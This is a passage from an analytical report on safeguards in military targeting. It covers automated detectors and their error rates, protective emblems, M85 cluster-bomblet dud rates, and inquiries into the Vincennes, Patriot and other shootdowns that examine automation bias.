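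Arkin also wanted the system to send a message to military lawyers for review after an action, which he hoped would discourage soldiers from illegal attacks. The review would give an operator a reason to hesitate before breaking a rule, but no extra reason to question an attack the governor had permitted. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, because after handing in such a project "you get little or no feedback".

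### MinAI, a machine that only withholds fire

*AI in Weapons*, by the Australian defence researchers Scholz and Galliott, proposes a much narrower device called MinAI, for "minimally-just" artificial intelligence. People would choose the target through the normal process, and the weapon could only abort the attack. It would do so if it recognised a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected location, a sign of surrender, or perhaps a wounded soldier.

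MinAI reacts only to protected objects that the targeting staff did not expect. If a hospital has lost its legal protection and a commander has lawfully approved a strike, staff would record that in the target data, and MinAI would not stop the missile on detecting the red cross on the roof. This keeps the weapon from overruling a deliberate decision, so the device offers no protection if that decision is wrong.

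The case for MinAI is that its errors do not make a weapon attack anyone whom people had not already targeted. If it fails to detect a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have with an ordinary missile, and if it misidentifies a painted advertisement as a red cross, the attacker loses a lawful strike. Scholz and Galliott argue that Arkin's more complex design, which has to weigh obligations and proportionality, is more likely to introduce fatal errors of its own.

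This is a good argument as long as the people who choose targets keep checking as carefully as before. Scholz and Galliott warn that operators may come to depend on machines for difficult decisions and lose their own moral skills. They apply this warning to ambitious systems that are hard to explain, but not to MinAI, even though a safeguard that rarely intervenes seems especially easy to take for granted.

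Scholz and Galliott pay more attention to deliberate deception. Fighters might paint a red cross on an ammunition store, which the law of war prohibits. Scholz and Galliott argue that forces could check new crosses with the Red Cross, and that such an obvious marking would stand out in surveillance. An enemy might also paint over a real emblem with a pattern that looks like ordinary wear to people but confuses the software.

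The evidence for that second trick is mixed. In one experiment they describe, researchers put such patterns on stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a speed-limit sign. Another team tried a similar set-up and found no errors. The explanation was that the first team had cropped the signs out of the pictures by hand, whereas a system in use has to find the sign itself, from changing angles and distances. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) still gives stickers on stop signs as an example of how small changes can mislead a model. Scholz and Galliott want to publish the code and images so that anyone can look for weaknesses. But their paper is a proposal and reports no trial of a weapon fitted with MinAI.

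### How detectors work, and how accurate they are

Arkin's governor and MinAI both depend on software that recognises what is in front of a sensor. Athena AI, an Australian system, is one commercial example. The Queensland Government's *Athena AI* describes it as combining computer vision, decision support and a user display. Riotact (2023), a Canberra news site, reports on vision software that labels weapons, vehicles, red crosses, red crescents and people with their hands raised.

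Object-detection software usually relies on a neural network, a program with a large number of adjustable weights. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting the weights until the network's output matches the labels. Given a new picture, the software draws a box around each object it detects and assigns it a label and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. It can only assign labels that were in its training library.

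The developer or user then chooses a confidence threshold, and the detector displays only objects that score above it. Suppose a man half hidden by a wall scores 0.4 as a person and a goat scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector marks neither and misses the man. With a threshold of 0.3, it marks both, and the crew gets a false alarm about the goat. No threshold gets both right, because the goat scores higher than the man. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and reducing both requires a better detector, a better sensor or a closer look.

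The score may also be a poor guide to how likely the system is to be right. Livingstone cites an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence score was 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result in 2021, said the program had been trained on the wrong data. Setting a strict confidence threshold would have given very little protection against its errors.

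Other systems also show a gap between results on test images and in real conditions. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes an algorithm that recognised vehicles and other mobile objects with at least 95 per cent accuracy. The Pentagon's figures, which Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone repeats, were much lower for Maven, the targeting system that US forces later used in Iran. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility.

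Those figures are out of date, since they describe software from 2024 or earlier. They also come from different tasks and images, so the fall from 95 to 60 per cent doesn't measure the effect of war on a single program. In March 2026, Matviyuk estimated that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the Ukrainian front, because troops camouflage them. That is a manufacturer's impression of one battlefield, and he thought the technology would do better against targets in the open.

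All of these figures measure how often software identifies objects, mostly military ones, and none is a miss rate for people near a target. A single percentage also doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics of autonomous weapons wrongly treat reliability as a simple measure that anyone can easily derive. The same objection applies to manufacturers who advertise one number. Athena AI (2023) names an Australian defence science group and Deakin University as independent reviewers of its system. To judge the system as a safeguard, a buyer would want the reviewers' miss and false-alarm rates for each protected category, by day and night and at several distances.

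Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain that such detail matters because a network's performance can fall quickly when real scenes differ from its training pictures, and because engineers have trouble tracing the cause of a particular error among millions or billions of weights. In facial recognition, error rates for some groups of people have been up to hundreds of times higher than for others. A detector of whole bodies may not have this problem, but if it did, an average error rate could hide it. *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023) reports that painting weapons in unusual colours makes vision software fail in some cases. If the software then overlooks a rifle, the error may spare a fighter, but mistaking a camera for a rifle may kill a journalist.

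### What an alarm or a silence is worth

The value of a detector's output depends on the detector's accuracy and on how often civilians are present. Suppose an armed force plans 1,000 strikes, 50 of them with civilians near the target. Its detector gives a warning for 90 per cent of the strikes where civilians are present and a false alarm for 10 per cent of the others.

The detector warns of civilians in 45 of the 50 strikes where they are present and misses 5. In the other 950 strikes, it gives 95 false alarms and 855 correct all-clears. The crews therefore see 140 alarms, of which only 45 are right, and 860 all-clears, of which only 5 are wrong. Although the detector catches 90 per cent of the cases with civilians, about two in three of its warnings are false, because strikes without civilians are far more common.

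If the detection rate falls to 50 per cent, perhaps because of fog, the detector misses civilians in 25 of the 50 cases where they are present. The table also covers two other thresholds for the original detector, and a more crowded area. All the rates are invented.

| Detector and setting | Alarms | Right alarms | All-clears | Wrong all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 140 | 45 | 860 | 5 |
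| 50% detection, 10% false alarms | 120 | 25 | 880 | 25 |
| Lower threshold: 98% detection, 30% false alarms | 334 | 49 | 666 | 1 |
| Higher threshold: 70% detection, 2% false alarms | 54 | 35 | 946 | 15 |
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms, civilians near 500 of 1,000 targets | 500 | 450 | 500 | 50 |

In its first 100 strikes with the original detector, a crew gets about 14 alarms. If it investigates them all, it finds civilians four or five times and nobody the rest of the time. Each fruitless search takes time and may let the target escape, so the crew learns to dismiss alarms. It also learns to trust all-clears, because it gets about 86 of them and there is a better than even chance that all are correct. Both habits fit what the crew has seen, and psychologists have studied them in laboratory experiments on complacency.

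The crew may not notice when the detector gets worse. In fog, with the detection rate down to 50 per cent, an all-clear is still right 97 per cent of the time. A crew with no detector would be right 95 per cent of the time if it always assumed that no civilians were present. Wrong all-clears are also hard to discover, because somebody has to find the bodies and report them to the crew, whereas the crew can recognise a false alarm as soon as it looks.

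The detector in the last row of the table is as good as the one in the first row, but in a crowded city one all-clear in ten is wrong, compared with one in 172 in the first row. Crews who had good reason to trust the detector in open country would therefore trust it too much in a city.

The alarm threshold that works best for the machine on its own may work worse once crews have adapted to it. The lower threshold leaves only one wrong all-clear, but it produces 334 alarms, of which 285 are false. If crews respond by ignoring half of all alarms at random, they ignore about 24 of the 49 correct ones, and civilians are in danger in about 25 strikes. The higher threshold produces only 54 alarms, and if crews take all of them seriously, civilians are in danger in 15 strikes.

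### Emblems that sensors can recognise

A red cross has a simple, standard shape, so it should be easier to recognise than a civilian, but people often fail to recognise it from the air. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses hospitals in Yemen that the Saudi-led coalition attacked by mistake, even though they displayed a red crescent and had reported their locations. Most of the attacks on Yemeni hospitals were strikes made at short notice. Darkness, dust and cloud can hide an emblem, and an infrared sensor registers heat, so it may not pick up a difference in colour. A detector that looks for red crosses in infrared images would have the same difficulty as a pilot viewing them.

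Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that software may not recognise emblems even in good conditions, because developers train military models mainly on threats. It reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise humanitarian workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. Aid workers may also resemble soldiers to a program that looks for patterns, since they travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store food in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. Many display their organisation's logo instead of a Geneva Conventions emblem.

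Just Security proposes a pass/fail test that an algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Such a test would cost little compared with most weapons trials and would expose a system that had never learned to recognize the emblem. Choosing the images would be the hard part, because an algorithm could pass on clear photographs of a red cross from above and still fail on a faded one at dusk. The test would therefore need to include the conditions in which pilots fail to recognize the emblem.

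In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues propose that hospitals transmit a signal instead of relying on a visible sign. They work at the German armed forces' staff college and university in Hamburg. In their scheme, a hospital's radar beacon transmits continuously. An approaching weapon receives the signal, determines its own position by satellite navigation, and calculates where the beacon is. It then checks a database for a protected facility at that location. If there is one, the weapon sends a radio query to an electronic tag at the hospital and, after receiving a reply, breaks off the attack and leaves the area.

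Requiring all of these steps makes a hospital harder to fake, but a real hospital may go unrecognised if any step fails. If the weapon cannot reach the database, Hinck and colleagues suggest referring the decision to a person. Walls and other radio signals can interfere with the tag, whose range varies from a few metres to several kilometres. For a missile flying at 250 metres per second, a reply from a tag with a range of only a few metres would come too late. Armies would also have to refit or retire their older weapons.

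People on the move are harder to protect, because a wounded soldier can't carry a radar beacon. Hinck and colleagues consider instead tagging every portable weapon in the world, so that a munition would treat anyone without a tag as protected. They acknowledge that this depends on all nations being willing. It would also reward cheating, since a fighter with an untagged rifle would count as a civilian.

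The digital emblem of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would mark the computer systems and data of hospitals and aid organisations, so that anyone who breaks into a network can tell that the law protects it. It is a safeguard against cyberattacks and would not stop a drone. Just Security reports that the ICRC is exploring a next-generation emblem to protect against autonomous weapons, but that the existing proposals are too technically demanding to be widely adopted soon. If only wealthy hospitals could afford an electronic emblem, crews might assume that a building without one was not a hospital, just as they might if a hospital were missing from a no-strike list.

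### Self-destruct devices and the M85

A self-destruct device protects civilians after an attack by destroying explosives that would otherwise lie in fields and gardens. The best-measured example is the M85, an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell carries 49 of them and releases them several hundred metres above the ground. The shell's spin helps arm each bomblet by moving a slide that brings the detonator under a striker. The bomblet should then explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning delay element should set it off shortly afterwards.

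Many governments regarded the M85 as the best bomblet of its kind, and its manufacturer claimed that fewer than 1 per cent failed to explode. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared such claims with trial results and with what deminers found after two wars. King was a former British bomb-disposal officer, and his co-authors worked for Norway's defence research establishment and Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance organisation.

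| Where the figure comes from | Dud rate |
|---|---|
| British commanders' assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian trial, 2006, average | 1.11% |
| Same trial, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% |
| Trial in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Recollection of a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert, Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% |
| Three strike sites in southern Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The Iraqi figure is rough, because it comes from one man's memory of finding two to four duds per shell. The Lebanese figures are firmer. King and colleagues verified 19 places where Israel had used the M85 in its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and studied six in detail, four of them with a full search of the surface and the soil below. They had enough evidence to calculate a dud rate at three of the six. They left out shells that had failed to open properly, including three at one site that accounted for 43 duds, so their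 figures understate how many duds the villagers faced.

The sample is also biased the other way, towards high dud rates, because clearance teams reported sites where they had found duds. A strike that left none would not have been listed. At another site, a different organisation estimated a rate of only 1.5 to 3 per cent after a limited search, though it expected a fuller search to find more duds. But this bias can hardly explain the whole difference. If each bomblet independently had a 1 per cent chance of failing, only about one shell in 7,500 would leave five or more duds out of 49. The average for all M85s in Lebanon might well be below 10 per cent, but the claim of less than 1 per cent is not credible for the sites the team surveyed.

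#### Why the trials looked better

The Norwegian army fired the bomblets onto flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for a fuze that works on impact. In war, bomblets also land in mud, snow and trees. Norway had once planted spruces on the range and found that no bomblets got caught in them, but olive trees in Lebanon caught many.

Hard ground also meant that the trial barely tested the self-destruct device. Of 9,408 bomblets in 2006, 9,304 exploded, but the self-destruct device set off only 26 of them. It failed in nine others, which lay armed on the ground. The trial therefore tested only 35 self-destruct devices, and about a quarter of them failed. Without the devices, the overall dud rate would have been 1.38 per cent instead of 1.11.

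The other 95 duds had never armed properly. The M85's backup depends on the same arming process as its main fuze, a weakness that matters for safeguards in general. When a bomblet is damaged on leaving the shell, or loses the ribbon that should steady its fall, both can fail together. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of both failing.

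The guns in the trials put less stress on the bomblets than some guns in service do. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which increases that stress and raises the dud rate. Norway's guns fired these shells at up to 791 metres per second, while the longer barrels that Israel and Britain use can reach 930. The bomblets used in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were older than those in the trials. Crews in battle also make mistakes in setting the fuzes. Even so, King and colleagues considered Lebanon a favourable case, with mostly hard ground, good weather and professional gunners under little enemy fire.

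The way officials reported results made the problem worse. The British defence ministry combined the 2.3 per cent dud rate from the 2005 trial with a 0.74 per cent rate from separate acceptance tests, and announced a rate of 1.9 per cent. Some manufacturers and governments count only "hazardous" duds, meaning armed ones. If 350 of 5,000 bomblets fail and only 35 of those are armed, the dud rate is 7 per cent but the hazardous dud rate is 0.7 per cent. Tests showed that rough handling can arm an unarmed M85 and set it off, so a dud left out of the hazardous count can still harm a child who picks it up.

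Self-destruct devices still have some value. The M85 left far fewer duds than the older American bomblets that Israel also fired, although King and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from the device and how much from newer, better manufacture. The older types made up most of the contamination. Duds of all types killed or injured at least 192 civilians and 29 deminers between the ceasefire and January 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon*.

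#### Mines and the cluster-munitions treaty

Landmines can have similar devices. A self-destructing mine blows itself up after a set period, while a self-deactivating mine typically stops working when its battery runs down. Scholz and Galliott note that the United States stayed outside the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and chose this technical solution instead. They consider such mines much less of a problem in clearly marked areas, such as the border zone between the two Koreas, but give no failure rates. The lesson of the M85 applies only partly here, because a jolt can move a bomblet's slide into the armed position but can't recharge a dead battery. However, the explosive is still in the ground, and a deminer can't easily tell which mines are dead.

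Norwegian People's Aid reports that governments negotiating a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 had the M85 findings and did not exempt bomblets with self-destruct devices. Israel stayed outside the treaty and, according to Ynetnews, responded to criticism of its conduct in Lebanon by switching to the M85.

Lithuania has since left the treaty, and supporters of cluster munitions again argue that improved safety and self-destruct mechanisms reduce the danger to civilians. In *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid replies that no new design on the market or in development changes the main conclusions of the M85 study. The organisation campaigns against these weapons, so its judgement of newer products deserves some caution. Its calculation of scale is harder to dispute. Israel fired roughly four million bomblets into southern Lebanon, and even a dud rate of 1 per cent would have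 left about 40,000 unexploded.

#### Did the device make gunners less careful?

The M85 is also one of the few weapons whose built-in safeguard an investigator has linked to less care by the people firing it. British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, mostly around Basra. Their commanders assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent, which would have left about 760 duds. King and colleagues estimate from the bomb-disposal expert's account that the real number was between 4,000 and 8,000. Anyone who used the official rate to weigh civilian harm against military advantage would have underestimated the danger from duds by a factor of at least five.

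Human Rights Watch writes that new self-destruct fuzes on cluster bomblets "lulled" the British into taking less care. British rules required an observer or a drone camera to confirm that no civilians were present, yet bomblets landed in residential parts of Basra and killed people. Better fuzes were no reason to fire into those areas, since they don't protect civilians from bomblets that explode on impact as intended. But Human Rights Watch's claim is weakened by the fact that American gunners also fired cluster munitions into Iraqi neighbourhoods, mostly using older bomblets with far higher dud rates, so confidence in the fuzes cannot be the only explanation.

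## Accident investigations from 1988 to 2024

Nobody recorded what the British gunners outside Basra were thinking, so the claim that better fuzes made them careless remains a guess. The evidence about air-defence crews is firmer, because their computers store sensor measurements that investigators can compare with what the crew reported. Two cases come up constantly in writing about over-reliance. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner that its own radar showed climbing, and in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft after their computers had reported incoming missiles. Writers often attribute the first case to too little trust in a machine and the second to too much, but the official reports support the second explanation better than the first.

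### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airfield. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft, and all 290 people on board died. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his findings and the comments of two superiors, who disagreed about which mistakes had mattered.

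The crew had several safeguards against such an error. They could question an aircraft through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the aircraft's transponder answers a radio signal with a code. Military aircraft can answer in Mode II, and any aircraft can in Mode III. The ship's Aegis combat system measured height and speed by radar. The officers also knew where the civil air corridors ran, and they could warn an aircraft by radio and see whether it replied or turned away.

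The first error began with IFF. Flight 655 answered in Mode III throughout. The sailor responsible for identification selected the aircraft on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The console kept receiving replies from around the airfield, because an operator had to move its reception window by hand. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II code that the console received. Intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14 fighters, so the sailor announced an F-14. The code appeared only once, and the ship's main radar system never recorded it.

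The second error concerned the airliner's altitude. The ship's tapes recorded it at 11,000 feet when it was 15 nautical miles away, 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile, and 13,500 feet when the missile hit. In the last minute, the petty officer serving as tactical information coordinator repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display showed it climbing. By the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. He testified that data to him "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

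Rogers was watching the gunboats and learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He generally left reading the displays to operators who were better trained for it, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. His adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because nobody had picked up a fighter's radar emissions.

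Fogarty asked a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy to explain the reports of a descent. They attributed them to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once the petty officer believed an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the evidence to fit. Fogarty also left open the possibility that someone had confused the altitude with the range, which was falling as the aircraft came closer. The petty officer may have mixed up the two numbers himself, or he may have read out the range and his listeners took it for the altitude.

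How much the false reports mattered is unclear. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal and sent the air-threat adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have settled the matter, because an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield in the middle of a battle, was heading for the ship and was ignoring warnings. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. If Crowe was right, reading the display correctly might not have saved the airliner. Fogarty, however, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's computer alone.

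*Vincennes* is a weak example of algorithm aversion. It counts as one only if Aegis had identified a civilian airliner, as Kahn and colleagues write. Aegis did show that the aircraft was climbing, but Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that no sensor reading clearly ruled out an F-14. So the crew had no advice to reject. They overlooked a correct number, partly because they had already believed a misleading reading from another device. Most of the harm from misplaced trust came from trusting colleagues.

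*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, puts more of the blame on the design of Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built the system, argued for an indicator that would show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis was deployed without one, so during combat operators had to compare altitude readings from different moments in their heads or on a scratch pad. Crowe, too, wanted the Navy to look into displaying the words "ascending" or "descending".

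Another account traces the error to the track numbers that the Aegis computer gives each aircraft. The *Vincennes* first knew Flight 655 as 4474, while a nearby frigate had entered it as 4131, and the computer may have merged the two entries and kept 4131. Moments later, 4474 referred to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A crew member who asked about 4474 would have got a correct report of a descent, but for the wrong aircraft. Kristen Dotterway reconstructed this sequence at the Naval Postgraduate School, and *The Vicennes incident*, a paper from the same school, explores how far the switch could have contributed. The evidence is not conclusive. Fogarty had found no case of two aircraft sharing one number on the data link during the critical minutes, which excludes a similar fault but not necessarily this one. If the account is true, the crew trusted the computer's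 answer without realizing that the track number now referred to another aircraft.

### The Tornado, March 2003

Patriot missiles mistakenly killed three military aircrew, two British and one American, in Iraq in 2003. The incidents are still relevant to civilian safety because airliners near an air-defence battery depend on the same radar classification and on similar transponders.

The conditions favoured false alarms. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. An operator who had heard that the system was right 99.99 per cent of the time would not have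 known that its warnings were wrong so often.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The Patriot hit the Tornado just after it began its descent, killing both airmen instantly.

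Several safeguards had already failed. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The air force had a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew about the fault.

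The battery could have sent a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had to reach their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

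Both crews in this encounter misread silence. The airmen got no warning from their transponder and assumed it worked. The soldiers got no reply from the aircraft and took that as a sign of an enemy. Neither crew could see the reason for the silence, just as someone who searches a no-strike list and finds nothing can't see why.

The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The board judged that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The board thus came about as close as official inquiries do to concluding that less trust would have prevented a death. But it listed firing doctrine and training as one of eight contributory factors, and the summary does not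 rank them.

How much the crew could have checked depends on how long they had. The British board put that time at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals, but they lead to different judgements of the crew. With a minute, the soldiers might have asked the neighbouring battery whether it saw the same object, but in 10 seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the computer's label, knowing that rejecting it might kill them if the missile was real.

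The American inquiry described the same event more simply. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command officials said the failed transponder had led the Patriot system to misidentify the aircraft, and the investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The two countries had shared their evidence, so their accounts differed mainly in emphasis. If a crew can follow every procedure and still shoot down a friendly aircraft, its compliance is not evidence that the procedures required enough checking.

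### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Two days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. According to *Machine Failing*, coalition pilots had come to fear Patriot radars because the batteries locked on to them so often.

By then, commanders had added their own safeguard. The psychologist Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that they told batteries to keep the computer in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The system could still track and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted crews to check again before each shot.

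On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when several worked close together and followed the same aircraft. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its seeker to find the missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

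The officer never took a second look at the track because the order to ready the launcher also started the attack. He either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Complacency does not fully explain the error, since he had not decided to trust the false track and may well have meant to examine it. Separate commands to ready the launcher and to fire would have given him the chance to do so.

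An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley objects that the board judged him in hindsight. It already knew the track was false and could pick out the evidence, whereas the officer had to find that evidence among everything else on his screen. Hawley says the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do.

The public finding was different. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries had misidentified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard procedures for launching the missiles, though Central Command's summary did not explain which ones. The two versions describe different technical faults. In one, the computer detected an aircraft and mislabelled it. In the other, it registered a missile where there was nothing, and the interceptor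 later found an aircraft by chance. More careful identification might have helped in the first case, but in the second there was no aircraft at the symbol's position to identify.

### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the trouble to a decision made before most of the 2003 crews could have enlisted. Patriot's engineers took its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything that met the criteria at that altitude would have been a warhead, and hesitating could have been disastrous. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners and friendly jets. The Army recognised this difference at first, and its guidance when it introduced Patriot in 1984 said not to use the automatic mode.

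During the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step, so crews switched Patriot batteries to automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results, but the record was less favorable. In the last days of the war, a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, because its computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer so long without restarting it.

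After the war the Army reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews, although operational tests had shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. The training courses did not include those results. Hawley quotes classified investigations that criticised "rote drills" and a culture of trusting the system "without question". The Army's board called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Patriot also depended on crews staying alert, which was hard in a job that Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

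Hawley concludes that the operators showed automation bias, but warns against blaming them too much. His testimony carries weight because he had described most of these dangers in a 1992 paper, before the incident, though he also had a professional interest in being proved right. His evidence concerns training, doctrine and habits of command. It shows that the Army encouraged uncritical trust, but not how far that trust, rather than fear or lack of time, led the particular soldiers to fire on the Tornado.

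The Defense Science Board reached a similar view on technical grounds, finding that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for the conditions in Iraq. It also found that the encrypted IFF had performed very badly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The crews therefore had a poor second source for checking the computer. Telling them to be more sceptical would have achieved little unless they also had a better one.

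### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, asked whether the Army and the Navy had taught their crews different attitudes to similar machines. They could make this comparison because Patriot and Aegis have such similar settings.

The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews had very little time to decide about ballistic missiles. In the Navy, several qualified sailors work on identifying each radar track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Aegis crews can also automate individual tasks, such as sending IFF queries or removing clutter from the screen, without handing over the decision to fire. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or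 nothing and gives operators few chances to step in.

The comparison is useful, but it rests on a handful of accidents 15 years apart. The missions also differed, since the *Vincennes* had minutes to judge an aircraft and Patriot crews mainly had to stop missiles. Some of the evidence for the Navy's caution comes from a 1991 training manual, written three years after the *Vincennes* fired, so the caution may be partly a result of that disaster. The manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but it also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, the crew must assume an enemy, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

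Adding people does not guarantee an independent check either. After 2003, the Army tested a larger command post for Patriot, modelled on the combat information centre on Aegis cruisers, because it no longer considered two people in a van enough. But the *Vincennes* crew made its mistakes in such a centre. Three other sailors supported the petty officer's report that the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not tell whether any of them had reached that conclusion separately. If all four were relying on the same voice on the same circuit, they may have provided only one check.

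The Navy's approach has had at least one more failure. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reports that both aviators ejected safely. The ship's group had been in the area for a week and had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen hours before. The Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some systemic. The crew of the *Vincennes* had also been under stress and expecting attack, which suggests that a service that prefers human judgement can still put people in conditions where they judge badly.

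### Kunduz, flight 752, Kabul and the aid convoy in Gaza

Four later disasters that killed civilians are usually attributed to different weaknesses. In 2015, an aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, that was on the no-strike list. The crew did not have the list, and their headquarters did not check it in time.

An Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran in January 2020. The common explanation starts with a misaligned unit, which misled its operators about the direction the airliner was flying. They relied on bad data, as the Patriot crews did. Whether they relied on it too much depends on what else they could have consulted and how long they had.

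The American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 is usually attributed to confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. Nobody has established that an automated system caused it. The case is a useful warning, because the crew's mistake could easily have been taken for automation bias if a computer had suggested the same target.

In Gaza in 2024, World Central Kitchen had given the Israeli army the route of its convoy, but the information did not reach the operators of the drones that attacked it, so they could not have relied on it too much. The aid workers may have relied on the notification, though, since they had good reason to think the drone operators knew who they were.

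These accounts show where a failure occurred but are too brief to show why. The headquarters responsible for the Kunduz attack might have been slow to check the list because of over-reliance, if its staff assumed that the crew had already checked it, or simply because the staff were overloaded.

### The air-defence cases by cause

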